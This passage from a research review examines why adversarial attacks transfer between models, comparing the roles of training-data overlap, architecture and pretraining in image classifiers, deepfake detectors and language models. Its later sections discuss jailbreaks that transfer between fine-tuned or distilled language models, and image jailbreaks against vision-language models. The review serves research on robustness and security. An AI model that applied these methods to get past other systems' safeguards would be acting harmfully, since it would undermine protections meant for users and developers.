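The results for birds, aircraft and cars are well above chance, but those for CIFAR-10 and STL-10 are not, even though ImageNet has many kinds of dog, cat, ship and truck. The attack worked better on SVHN, whose digits have much less to do with ImageNet's classes. Concept overlap therefore doesn't predict the order of these results. But the target models, image sizes and starting pictures also changed with the dataset, so the results can't isolate the effect of concept overlap.

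Gonçalves and colleagues also compared layers of the ResNet-50 on ImageNet classes that the generator had not trained on, and found that middle layers worked best. They attribute the weaker results of the last layers to features that are too specific to the dataset and its classes. This is consistent with the advantage that feature-space attacks had in the experiments with proxy classes.

A surrogate with a much wider range of concepts can do far better. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, as the surrogate and described the chosen class in words. The researchers looked for a single perturbation for any picture, using photographs from a larger version of ImageNet with the target model's 1,000 classes removed. At a budget of 32/255, the perturbation made ordinary ImageNet models predict "hen" 69.7% of the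 time on average, compared with 28.2% for the best of three earlier attacks using the same surrogate.

The photographs used for the attack shared no classes with the target model, but concept overlap was still high because CLIP had trained on about two billion captioned images and the attacker knew the names of all the target model's classes. Some of the target model's training images may also have been among the CIFAR- or ImageNet-like web images in CLIP's training data.

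Xu and colleagues did test the role of the target model's other classes. Let s_t measure how well the change in CLIP's representation of the picture matches the description of the chosen class, and s_k how well it matches that of another class k. The attack minimises

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_t}}{e^{s_t} + \sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Ignoring the other classes and maximising only the match with the chosen one reduced targeted success on four types of ImageNet model from 63–85% to 14–25%. Moving a picture towards "hen" is evidently not enough if the same change also moves it towards "partridge". An attacker who uses a proxy class from another label set has this problem too, because the classes that compete with the proxy in the surrogate differ from those that compete with the chosen class in the target model.

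Xu and colleagues tested attacks on photographs of 83 celebrities. Attacks that used text descriptions did poorly because CLIP only weakly associates most people's names with their appearance. Success rose above 90% when they replaced the names with four photographs of each person. CLIP already had features that could distinguish the faces, so the attacker only lacked a way to specify the right ones. Low success with a poorly chosen proxy may therefore mean that the attack targeted the wrong features, although the two models share suitable ones.

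### Other measures of relatedness

Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020) tested one model on the other's data before the correspondence matrix was introduced. In *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, they studied models that recognise activities such as sitting from motion sensor data. They compared the target model's accuracy on the surrogate's test data with the rate at which targeted attacks transferred to it. Both were high when the models had the same training data and low when their data came from different collections that shared only some activities. In one such case, a targeted attack succeeded 91% of the time on the surrogate and 6% of the time on the target model.

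Sah and Ghasemzadeh take this as evidence that shared features drive transfer, but their cases also differed in who wore the sensors and where. Accuracy also requires shared labels, so it can't be used when the label sets are disjoint, whereas the correspondence matrix can.

Comparing hidden layers would not require shared labels either. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) used centered kernel alignment, which measures whether two networks treat the same pairs of pictures as similar. With these scores, they could predict the success of some kinds of transferred attack with over 90% accuracy, but the results varied between subsets of the data. They compared standard image classifiers with different architectures and did not vary the label sets, so it is unknown whether the measure would have identified boats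 as a poor proxy for large vehicles.

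## Attacks that transfer across unrelated image domains

Untargeted attacks, unlike attacks aimed at a proxy class, don't seem to need two models whose classes have something in common. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) reported in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* that perturbations learned from paintings, cartoons or medical images fooled ImageNet classifiers up to about 99% of the time. But the highest rates come from surrogates that were themselves trained on ImageNet, and the attack is much weaker without them, so the result doesn't rule out overlap as the main determinant of transfer.

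### Training a generator

Naseer and colleagues don't search for a new perturbation for each picture. They train a generator to turn a picture x into an altered picture x′, and then clip the result to the budget ε. The frozen surrogate processes both pictures. If its scores for class k are a_k on the original and a′_k on the altered picture, the training adjusts the generator to increase

$$-\log \frac{e^{a'_y - a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k - a_k}}$$

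Here y can be the class the surrogate assigns to the original image, so the images need no labels. A painting of a harbour, for example, gets whichever ImageNet class the surrogate scores highest.

The loss uses differences in scores because an ordinary classification loss gives a weak signal when the surrogate is confident. The slope of the ordinary loss with respect to a′_y is the probability of class y minus 1, so at a probability of 0.99 it is only −0.01. With the new loss, all the differences are zero before the generator changes the picture, so with 1,000 classes the slope is 1/1,000 − 1 = −0.999. In a test with paintings and a ResNet-152 surrogate, the new loss raised the fooling rate on four other ImageNet models by 7 to 9 points. The fooling rate is the share of pictures whose predicted label changes, including pictures that the model had already misclassified.

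### Whose pictures matter

These attacks involve three sets of training images: the generator's, the surrogate's and the target model's. Only the last two determine the overlap between the surrogate and the target. In the next table, every surrogate and target model was trained on ImageNet, so their training data overlapped completely, whatever images the generator used. The table shows fooling rates at a perturbation budget of 10/255.

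| Surrogate and target model | Generator trained on paintings | On comics | On ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 on VGG-19 | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| VGG-16 on ResNet-152 | 47.9% | 58.2% | 52.6% |
| VGG-19 on ResNet-152 | 41.0% | 42.6% | 53.0% |
| ResNet-152 on VGG-16 | 87.0% | 88.9% | 95.4% |

Training the generator on images from outside ImageNet lowered the attack's success rate by at most 12 points and sometimes raised it. With an Inception-v3 surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255, training on paintings worked better than training on ImageNet against three target models trained to resist attacks (65% to 75%, compared with 36% to 61%). The generator apparently learns what the surrogate responds to, and can do so from any varied collection of images. An attacker therefore doesn't need the target model's training images to train a generator, but these results don't show how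 well attacks transfer when the surrogate itself was trained on other data.

### A surrogate trained on chest X-rays

One surrogate with different training data was ChexNet, a DenseNet-121 trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. The table gives the fooling rates of ChexNet-based attacks on two ImageNet models, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, in that order. The rates on a third model, a DenseNet-121, were slightly lower than those on ResNet-50.

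| Generator trained on | Budget 10/255 | Budget 16/255 | Budget 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generator, random noise | 23.6% / 18.1% | 33.8% / 25.8% | 61.1% / 47.2% |
| Chest X-rays | 40.8% / 22.0% | 62.1% / 34.5% | 88.1% / 62.2% |
| Paintings | 47.1% / 31.5% | 66.5% / 47.5% | 87.1% / 69.1% |
| Comics | 48.5% / 33.7% | 67.8% / 51.8% | 87.9% / 71.9% |

The success rates of about 88% and 72% that Naseer and colleagues emphasise are for the largest budget, at which random noise alone changed 61% and 47% of the labels. At 10/255, the generator trained on X-rays was barely more effective than noise on ResNet-50. Noise is also a weak control, because changes that vary independently from pixel to pixel tend to cancel out within a network. A striped or blotchy pattern made without a surrogate model would be a fairer comparison.

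To judge how much the X-ray surrogate loses, one needs the same attack with an ImageNet surrogate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, ran it with a DenseNet-169 at the same budget of 10/255. These are the target models' accuracies:

| Target model | No attack | Random noise | X-ray surrogate, comics generator | ImageNet surrogate and generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 71.0% | 64.7% | 45.8% | 7.9% |
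| ResNet-50 | 74.6% | 70.7% | 59.3% | 6.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.2% | 70.3% | 60.4% | 5.1% |

The X-ray surrogate achieved about two fifths of the ImageNet surrogate's effect on VGG-19 and about a fifth on the other two models. The comparison combines results from two papers and two sizes of DenseNet. The generators also used different pictures, but the earlier results suggest that the choice of pictures changes the effect by much less than this gap. ChexNet could be a poor surrogate because it learned a narrow task rather than because it was trained on X-rays. Testing a surrogate trained on an equally narrow task with ImageNet photographs would distinguish between these explanations.

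Overlap may also contribute to the effect that remains. Medical networks often start from ImageNet weights, and Naseer and colleagues do not report whether ChexNet did. They also trained networks from scratch on two halves of ImageNet with 500 classes each. Those networks could have provided a cleaner test, but they used them only to compare loss functions.

### From ImageNet to birds, cars and house numbers

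Zhang and colleagues reversed the direction, using ImageNet surrogates to attack models trained on seven other datasets. Their generator ignores the surrogate's class scores. If f_L(x) is the output of a middle layer L, it learns to minimise

$$\cos\big(f_L(x'),\, f_L(x)\big)$$

so that the layer's response to the altered picture has as little as possible in common with its response to the original. The researchers avoided the last layer because they expected it to be too specific to ImageNet's classes. In ResNet-152, they attacked a layer in the third of the network's five stages.

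The table gives accuracy before and after the basic attack with a budget of 10/255. The first row is an average over six other ImageNet models, and each of the next three rows is an average over three target models.

| Target model's data | No attack | VGG-16 surrogate | DenseNet-169 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74–75% | 28.7% | 13.0% |
| 200 bird species | 86.9% | 47.9% | 30.1% |
| 196 car models | 93.6% | 59.9% | 34.4% |
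| 100 aircraft types | 92.1% | 45.4% | 23.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 57.4% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.3% | 22.5% | 39.0% |
| STL-10 | 77.6% | 69.5% | 69.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.0% | 90.4% | 86.1% |

With the DenseNet-169 surrogate, the bird, car and aircraft classifiers lost 63% to 75% of their correct answers, compared with 82% for the other ImageNet models. This is the best evidence against the strong form of the claim, since the attacker had none of the fine-grained labels. However, these classifiers could be easy targets because only small details separate one car model from another, so a modest disturbance can cause a mistake. Developers also usually start such classifiers from ImageNet weights, which would give them much in common with the surrogate despite the different datasets.

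The drop in accuracy on each dataset doesn't track how closely the dataset is related to ImageNet. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 have nearly the same ten classes of animals and vehicles, but accuracy fell by 22 to 36 points on CIFAR-10 and by only 8 on STL-10. Their images differ in size (32 and 96 pixels across), and so do the networks that classify them. The attack was weak on house numbers, which are the least related to ImageNet's objects, but digits are easy to recognise, so the model may have had a large margin against any disturbance.

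The surrogate's architecture mattered about as much as the dataset. Replacing VGG-16 with DenseNet-169 lowered accuracy on the fine-grained datasets by a further 18 to 26 points but raised it by 15 to 17 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The benefit of attacking a middle layer also depended on the target model's data. With the DenseNet-169 surrogate, other ImageNet models had 14.4% accuracy under the output-layer attack by Naseer and colleagues and 13.0% under the middle-layer attack. On the fine-grained datasets, accuracy was 61.9% under the output-layer attack and 29.2% under the middle-layer attack, which suggests that the last layers contain much that is specific to ImageNet. On the four coarser datasets, though, the two attacks were about equally effective on average (65.1% and 66.7%).

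Some of the loss between datasets comes from simple differences in brightness and contrast. The standard deviation of ImageNet's pixel values is about twice that of SVHN's. Zhang and colleagues therefore rescaled the pictures at random before they reached the surrogate during the generator's training:

$$RN(x) = \sigma\,\frac{x-\mu'}{\sigma'} + \mu$$

Here μ and σ are ImageNet's usual mean and standard deviation, while μ′ and σ′ are random. This lowered accuracy on SVHN from 86.1% to 81.5% with the DenseNet-169 surrogate, and on CIFAR-10 from 57.4% to 52.8% with VGG-16. An attacker can thus compensate slightly for the missing distribution overlap without any of the target model's data.

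Attacks transferred less well from a surrogate trained only on birds than from one trained on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues trained a generator against a ResNet-50 bird classifier, and under its attacks the target models kept 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 68% on cars and 58% on aircraft. When the surrogate was an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152, the same models' accuracy was 65%, 61% and 42%. The bird generator was trained on only 5,794 pictures and the ImageNet generator on 1.2 million, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the narrow range of subjects or the small number of pictures weakened the transfer.

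### Stronger attacks from 2025

*NAT* (2025) trains generators to attack neurons in the surrogate, and tests them on the same bird, car and aircraft datasets. One altered version of each picture lowered average accuracy from 90.8% to 40.9%, compared with 50.9% for the basic attack by Zhang and colleagues and 70.7% for the one by Naseer and colleagues. Accuracy fell to 18.0% when the attacker could submit up to ten versions, and to 12.4% with forty. Extra attempts would help the older attacks too, so the fair comparison is between single versions. On that measure, better methods have lowered accuracy by about 30 more points since 2019, with no increase in overlap.

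*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) achieved a broader result with a single perturbation added to every picture. The perturbation was computed using a pool of 64 surrogate image encoders from CLIP-type models and tested on nine other encoders with eight datasets. At a budget of 12/255, it removed an average of 75.6% of the target models' accuracy, compared with 69.2% for a pool of 16 surrogates and 48.4% for one surrogate. The same perturbation lowered photo-captioning scores by 25% to 64% on four models that combine an image encoder with a language model.

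The researchers call this transfer across domains because they attacked pictures of food, traffic signs, cars and other subjects. But the surrogate and target models had all learned from enormous collections of captioned web images, so their training data probably overlapped a great deal. Changing the pictures used to compute the perturbation made no difference, which again suggests that the surrogates' training matters more.

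The same perturbation, tested against the same nine target models, had success rates ranging from 57% on STL-10 to 98% on CIFAR-100. The choice of images and classes can therefore change the success rate by about 40 points without any change in what the models share. Similar differences between datasets in other studies may have nothing to do with overlap in training data.

### Irrelevant overlap or shared low-level features

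These results may mean that overlap doesn't matter for untargeted attacks. They may also mean that overlap matters, but mainly overlap in low-level features such as edges and textures, which nearly all photographs have. In that case, the training data of a bird model and a car model would overlap a lot in the relevant sense, even if they shared no pictures or labels.

The first reading is hard to reconcile with the 60% to 80% drop in the attack's effect with the X-ray surrogate. The second has some direct support. When Zhang and colleagues attacked different layers of ResNet-152, attacking a shallow layer worked best against models trained on the coarser datasets, a middle layer against those trained on the fine-grained ones, and deep layers against other ImageNet models. If overlap were irrelevant, there would be no obvious reason for the best layer to depend on the target model's data.

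Blurring the perturbations also weakened them, as one would expect if they act on fine texture. When the attack by Naseer and colleagues used a VGG-16 surrogate, a blur three pixels wide removed about three quarters of the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about two fifths of the drop for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. These fractions aren't directly comparable, because three pixels are a larger part of a CIFAR-10 picture. Naseer and colleagues note that X-rays have little texture, which could explain why the generator trained on them did worse than the one trained on comics, though it was also trained on only a fifth as many pictures.

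Training data also seem to influence the patterns an attack exploits. Huang and colleagues found that encoders trained on aerial and satellite images produced perturbations that looked like such images. This fits the second reading better than the first, but we can't tell from a perturbation's appearance which part of it fools another model.

A cleaner test would vary low-level features and content separately. Researchers could copy a collection of photographs, changing the textures and edges in the copy but keeping the objects. They could then train networks from random weights on each version, with either the same labels or labels for a different task, and keep the architecture and amount of data constant. If overlap is irrelevant, transfer should be about the same in every combination. If transfer depends mainly on low-level features, it should fall when the textures and edges change,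 even with identical labels, and change little when only the labels differ. The networks would need similar accuracy and similar vulnerability to direct attacks, because a weak surrogate or a fragile target model could produce the same pattern.

This test would also have to account for a third possibility, that convolutional networks are sensitive to certain fine patterns because of their architecture, regardless of their training images. If so, attacks would transfer even between networks trained on artificial images without natural textures.

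The explanation that attacks transfer because of shared low-level features can't be refuted as it is usually stated. Someone can attribute any successful transfer to shared features that nobody has identified, and any failure to their absence. The difference between CIFAR-10 and STL-10 looks like a counterexample, since both contain photographs of similar things, but it may be due to smaller pictures having different edges and textures. The explanation becomes testable only if researchers choose a measure of low-level similarity before the attack, such as how similarly the models' early layers respond to the same pictures. If transfer stayed high as this measure fell, that would count against the explanation, provided the models were otherwise comparable.

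If low-level features do explain these results, the results provide little support for the strong form of the claim. The training data of nearly all models trained on photographs would overlap heavily in these features, so this overlap could explain why attacks transfer at all but not why one surrogate works twice as well as another.

### Why targeted success falls further

Targeted success is the product of two things:

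$$P(\text{chosen class}) = P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{chosen class} \mid \text{error})$$

A change of domain can leave the misclassification rate high while reducing the share of errors that land on the attacker's chosen label. Suppose a perturbation makes a 1,000-class model misclassify 90% of pictures, with the errors spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes. The model then gives the chosen label to only 90%/999, or about 0.09%, of the pictures.

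Shared edges and textures may be enough to cause such a disturbance. The generator by Zhang and colleagues needs no information about the target model's classes because it only has to change a layer's response. Making the target model predict a particular label also requires both models to associate the same features with the same class, which is less likely when their labels differ. The attacks from ImageNet on Places365 fit this explanation because targeted success was lower for related classes than for shared ones, while the error rate hardly changed.

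In *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) give a similar explanation. A targeted attack has to hide the original class and imitate another, but the middle-layer features that transfer best between models are not very sensitive to the label. They therefore trained a generator to match both the labels and the middle-layer features of pictures of the chosen class. The table gives targeted success at a budget of 16/255, averaged over six ImageNet target models and three chosen classes.

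| Surrogate | Generator trained on and tested with ImageNet photographs | With paintings |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 76% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 82% | 68% |
| DenseNet-121 | 71% | 62% |

The losses of 9 to 33 points are mostly larger than those for untargeted attacks when Naseer and colleagues trained their generator on paintings. But the two studies used different attacks and budgets, and the attacked pictures in the targeted study were also paintings. An earlier targeted method lost only 0 to 10 points in the same tests, so the size of the loss also depends on the attack. Wang, Yang and colleagues describe the surrogates as trained on paintings, but the surrogates had presumably trained on ImageNet, because the study used standard classifiers and compared their label predictions with those for ImageNet pictures. The attacker also had 1,300 ImageNet photographs of each chosen class, and the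 loss would probably have been greater without them.

An attacker can recover much of the targeted success by using a surrogate that has already learned the relevant concepts. Using CLIP and the class names, Xu and colleagues reached targeted success rates of up to 84% on commercial image search engines and up to 80% on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, without querying any of them to make the perturbation. The training data of these systems is not public, so its overlap with CLIP's is unknown.

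## Shared pretraining and architecture as rival explanations

Developers of large models usually download a pretrained network and fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller dataset of their own. Two companies can therefore fine-tune on separate data and still produce models that share most of their training, as with the pretrained retina networks of Bortsova and colleagues. If attacks transfer well between such models, a researcher who counts only the fine-tuning data might wrongly conclude that overlap doesn't matter.

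Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained checkpoint have the same architecture, pretraining data and starting weights. Shared architecture is a rival to data overlap as an explanation of transfer. Pretraining data are training data from an earlier stage, so they count towards sample overlap. Starting weights are harder to classify because they depend on the pretraining data but also on the random initialization and the order of the images. Two networks trained on ImageNet from different random initializations have the same training images but end up with different weights, so copies of one checkpoint have more in common than their pretraining data.

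A short calculation shows how a common start can hide the effect of the fine-tuning data. Suppose the two models' loss gradients both contain a part g₀ left over from pretraining. Fine-tuning adds u to the surrogate's gradient and v to the target's. Both additions are at right angles to g₀ and r times as long, and the cosine between them is c, which rises as the fine-tuning data overlap more. The gradient alignment of the two models is then

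$$\cos(g_0+u,\; g_0+v) = \frac{1 + c\,r^2}{1 + r^2}$$

When fine-tuning changes the models little (r = 0.5), alignment rises only from 0.8 to 1 as c goes from 0 to 1. When fine-tuning changes them a lot (r = 2), alignment rises from 0.2 to 1. The same difference in fine-tuning data can therefore appear to matter little in one experiment and a lot in another.

### Early evidence from handwritten digits

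*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2020) compared models with and without a common origin. In one experiment, the surrogate was trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST and the target on just 74 from USPS, a similar collection. The researchers used a single-step attack, with a perturbation limit equivalent to 16/255, on images that the target had classified correctly.

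| Origin of the two models | Target's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Separate random weights | over 80% |
| Both fine-tuned from a network trained on SVHN (house numbers) | 70.6% |
| Target fine-tuned from the surrogate | 17.5% |

The surrogate's and target's own datasets were the same in every row, so the differences come from the models' origins. Fine-tuning on 74 images probably changed the last target very little. Attacks made on the surrogate even fooled it more easily than attacks made on the target itself.

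Starting both models from the same pretrained network did not always help transfer. When the surrogate was trained on SVHN and the target on synthetic digits on coloured backgrounds, starting both from an MNIST network made transfer weaker, relative to direct attacks, than starting them from random weights. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because MNIST's plain handwritten digits look so different from both datasets. Fine-tuning may then have replaced most of what the two networks had in common, which corresponds to a large r.

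The similarity of the data also mattered when the target started from the surrogate's weights. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one MNIST target from a USPS network and another from an SVHN network, each trained on 5,000 images. USPS digits look more like MNIST's than SVHN digits do, and attacks made on the USPS network transferred better to the target fine-tuned from it. This fits the claim about overlap, but the USPS network may also have needed less change to classify MNIST, in which case its target kept more of the original weights.

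### Sixty deepfake detectors

To separate these influences, researchers have to vary them independently. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, did this with models that decide whether a picture of a face is real or manipulated. Serrano and colleagues had tested five such detectors, but without separating these influences. Mamede and colleagues trained 60, one for every combination of:

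- six backbones (the main body of the network), of which three are convolutional networks and three are transformers;
- two kinds of pretraining, on ImageNet or on a face-recognition dataset;
- five sets of manipulated faces, of which four contain one kind of manipulation each (face swapping, face reenactment, fully synthetic faces and face editing) and the fifth combines all four.

Each detector served as a surrogate against the other 59, which gives 3,540 ordered pairs for each attack. The researchers perturbed 2,000 manipulated test images with a budget of 8/255. For each target, they then measured the fraction of the fakes it had originally recognised that it now classified as real. Because the task has only two classes, this error rate is also the targeted success rate.

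The adversarial examples came from two attacks. One was AutoAttack, a standard combination of several methods. The other was a Carlini-Wagner attack averaged over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise, so that the perturbation would still work if the picture moved slightly. Both attacks fooled the surrogates almost 100% of the time. Averaged over all pairs of surrogate and target, AutoAttack fooled the target 7.2% of the time and the Carlini-Wagner attack 19.5%.

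### How the matching works

To measure the effect of a shared backbone, Mamede and colleagues hold the other properties of both detectors fixed. For example, they take surrogates with ImageNet pretraining that learned from face swaps, and targets with face-recognition pretraining that learned from synthetic faces. With six possible backbones on each side, there are 36 such pairs, and six of them share a backbone. The effect within this group h is the difference between two average error rates E:

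$$d_h = \bar{E}_{\text{same backbone}} - \bar{E}_{\text{different backbone}}$$

The final estimate is the plain average of d_h over all usable groups. There are 100 ways to fix the pretraining and training data of both detectors. Ten of these give both detectors the same pretraining and the same data, so a shared backbone would make them the same detector. That leaves 90 groups. The method is the same for the other properties. These are the estimated effects in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

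| Property that both detectors share | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner with random transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.3 (18.9 to 25.8) | 13.5 (9.7 to 17.3) |
| Pretraining | 9.4 (7.6 to 11.2) | 21.3 (16.4 to 26.1) |
| Training data | 3.2 (1.7 to 4.7) | 19.0 (14.6 to 23.5) |
| Broad family only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.8) | 7.1 (4.4 to 9.9) |

Under AutoAttack, a shared backbone mattered seven times as much as shared training data. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, shared training data mattered more than a shared backbone and about as much as pretraining, since the intervals for training data and pretraining overlap almost completely. The broad pattern held when Mamede and colleagues left out any one backbone or training set.

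The Carlini-Wagner attack transferred more often overall, but this doesn't explain the change in ranking. As a multiple of each attack's average error rate, the effect of a shared backbone fell from 3.1 to 0.7, while the effect of training data rose from 0.4 to 1.0. The effect of pretraining stayed about the same (1.3 and 1.1).

Mamede and colleagues suggest that a shared backbone gives two detectors similar decision boundaries close to an image, while shared data give them similar representations, and that the two attacks exploit these similarities differently. They did not measure gradients or representations to check this. Alternatively, the random transformations may remove patterns tied to exact pixel positions. Transformers divide a picture into a fixed grid of patches, and many convolutional layers also sample it at fixed intervals. Shifting the picture by up to 3%, or nearly seven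 pixels, would blur a perturbation that depends on such a grid. The Carlini-Wagner attack is also designed to fool the surrogate by a set margin, so testing this idea would require running that attack with and without the transformations.

### What counts as shared data in this experiment

The effect of shared pretraining could come from shared data or from shared starting weights. Networks with different backbones can't start from the same weights, and 750 of the 870 matched groups for pretraining pair different backbones. Even if sharing pretraining had raised the error rate by the maximum of 100 percentage points in each of the other 120 groups, the average effect in these 750 would still be more than 8 points under the Carlini-Wagner attack, so shared weights can't explain the whole effect. The same calculation doesn't rule out that explanation for AutoAttack, where the average effect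 is smaller.

Still, the two kinds of pretraining used different tasks as well as different images, with one teaching the networks to classify objects and the other to recognise people. The fine-tuning settings also differed, and the detectors pretrained on ImageNet were more accurate on the full mixture of manipulations (an average AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.69).

The figures for training data probably understate the effect of overlap in one respect. All 60 detectors trained on the same real faces, and only the manipulated faces differed, so even the pairs with "different" data shared much of their training set.

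In another respect, the figures may overstate the effect of shared training data. A detector trained on one kind of manipulation misses many fakes of other kinds, with an AUC of 0.51 to 0.91 on the full mixture. If a surrogate already classifies a fake as real by a sufficient margin, the Carlini-Wagner attack leaves the picture unchanged, and a target that recognises the fake will still detect it. Two detectors trained on the same manipulations tend to recognise the same fakes, so the attack alters more of the pictures that the target would otherwise detect. Some of the 19 points may reflect this rather than any shared weakness. Repeating the analysis on only the fakes that both detectors recognise would show how much.

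### The exception for face editing

The training data for the detectors covering all four manipulations included every manipulated image used to train the narrower detectors. When adversarial examples made with the Carlini-Wagner attack were transferred between these broader detectors and those for face swaps, reenactment or synthetic faces, the average error rate was 24% to 34%, depending on the manipulation and the direction of transfer. Between the broader detectors and the face-editing detectors, it was only 13% to 14% in both directions. Mamede and colleagues conclude that overlap alone does not determine transfer.

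The detectors' accuracy suggests a reason. Those trained on face editing had an AUC of 0.98 to 1.00 on edited faces, but only 0.55 to 0.76 on the full mixture. They may have relied on a trace that occurs only in edited faces, which a detector trained on all four kinds could largely ignore. If so, two models can share thousands of training images and still learn different features, because the rest of the training set determines which features are useful. Similarly, the ImageNet surrogate of Inkawhich and colleagues was trained on all the images used to train their 15-class models, but its adversarial examples transferred poorly to those models.

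### Choosing the best of many surrogates

Averages over pairs describe an attacker who picks one surrogate at random. Mamede and colleagues also considered the best result from many surrogates. For each target, they excluded surrogates that had the same backbone or whose training set contained all of the target's manipulated images. They counted an image as a success if either attack, run on any remaining surrogate, produced a version that fooled the target. On average, this happened for 64.5% of images, compared with 96.4% without the exclusions.

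The 64.5% is an upper bound, because a real attacker would have to know which version works. For a target trained on one kind of manipulation, 30 surrogates remain, and using two attacks with each gives 60 versions of each image. If the 60 attempts were independent, a 1.7% success rate for each would be enough to reach 64.5%. Half of the remaining surrogates shared the target's pretraining. The result shows that low average transfer is poor evidence that a model is safe, but it doesn't show how well attacks work without shared pretraining.

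The study trained each detector only once, so no two detectors share the same backbone, pretraining and data but differ in random seed. It therefore can't show how well attacks transfer when all three match. The confidence intervals reflect differences among the 60 detectors, but not how much the results would change if all the detectors were retrained.

### Close relatives and training methods

The small effect of broad architecture family suggests that two models' architectures have to be quite similar before the similarity helps an attacker much. Similarly, *Defense That Attacks* found that attacks on ImageNet classifiers transferred unusually well between models of the same design but different size, such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201, or the smallest and largest versions of EfficientNet.

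The way a model is trained can matter as much as its architecture. The same study compared ordinary training with adversarial training, using the same 2,000 photographs and a budget of 16/255. Averaged over 32 pairs of models, these were the targets' accuracies under attack:

| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

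All the models learned to classify ImageNet, yet their accuracy ranged from 13% to 48%. That range is wider than any single effect Mamede and colleagues found, and overlap in training data explains none of it. Adversarially trained models learn from altered copies of the photographs, so their training data arguably differ slightly from an ordinary model's, but their developers choose those alterations as part of the training method.

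### Language models with a common ancestor

Language models depend even more on shared pretraining, because few organisations can afford to train one from scratch. Most research on how attacks transfer between them concerns jailbreaks, inputs that make a model produce content it has been trained to refuse. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that jailbreaks made on a pretrained model transferred significantly better to its fine-tuned versions than jailbreaks made on unrelated models did.

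Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, give a mathematical reason why a common ancestor can matter so much. Suppose two networks compute exactly the same function, but the second stores its internal representations in rotated form. An altered input then has exactly the same effect on both. A perturbation added directly to the internal representation does not. If w is the direction in which the first network reads its output and Q is the rotation, the perturbation that works best on the first network has the following fraction of that effect on the second:

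$$R = \frac{w^\top Q w}{\|w\|^2}$$

For a random rotation in H dimensions, R is zero on average, and its typical size is about √(2/πH). With 4,096 dimensions, this is about 1.2%. Two models can therefore have the same training data, and even identical behaviour, without sharing this kind of weakness. (The feature-space attacks on image classifiers are different, because they alter the picture itself.)

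Gupta and colleagues tested this on 13 versions of one Llama model, fine-tuned on three datasets for different lengths of time. Internal perturbations transferred consistently between these versions, whichever dataset they were fine-tuned on, but hardly ever between independently developed models. The average cosine similarity between two models' representations of the same text was above 0.9 for the fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 for the independent models.

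Centered kernel alignment, which ignores rotations, was less useful because it was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned versions but also reached 0.99 for some pairs of independent models. These attacks seem to depend on the models inheriting the same internal coordinates from shared starting weights. Training another model from scratch on the same data would not reproduce those coordinates.

### Training one model on another's outputs

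Jailbreaks written as ordinary text don't need matching coordinates, because every model receives the same words. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They recorded how each model represented 10,000 harmless instructions and listed the 100 nearest neighbours of each instruction. If G and G′ are the sets of neighbour relations in two models, their similarity is

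$$\frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

Across all 380 model pairs, the more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. None of the highly similar pairs had weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

This correlation doesn't isolate training data, because models from the same family tend to share data, architecture and training methods. Angell and colleagues also changed the similarity directly through distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's outputs. The two models came from different families. The student learned from the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and, to keep its safeguards, from its own refusals of harmful ones.

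Similarity rose in all three pairs tested. The largest rise was from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the student and teacher agreed on about 59 of the 100 neighbours instead of 44. Jailbreaks that worked on the student then transferred better to the teacher, even though the student had never trained on the teacher's answers to harmful requests.

This distillation result is some of the best evidence that training data affect transfer, because the student's architecture and starting weights stayed the same. But the baseline was each student before distillation, so some of the gain could come from further fine-tuning in general. Training another copy of the student on a third model's answers would show whether the choice of teacher matters.

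The usual measures of overlap, such as comparing lists of training datasets, also miss overlap created by distillation. A student may share no training samples with its teacher, yet the teacher's answers pass on some of what the teacher learned from its own data. When Angell and colleagues distilled between models of the same family, similarity hardly changed. They point out that smaller models in a family are often already distilled from a larger one or trained on the same data.

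### Models that combine images and text

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, usually consist of a vision encoder and a language model joined by a small connector network. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested over 40 of them in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). Images optimised to jailbreak one model always worked on that model but had little or no effect on others. Sharing a vision encoder or language model made no difference, nor did optimising the image against eight models at once.

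The researchers found partial transfer only between nearly identical models. In one test, four models started from the same weights and trained on the same dataset, and all but the first also trained on additional data. An image that jailbroke the first model raised the harmfulness scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model.

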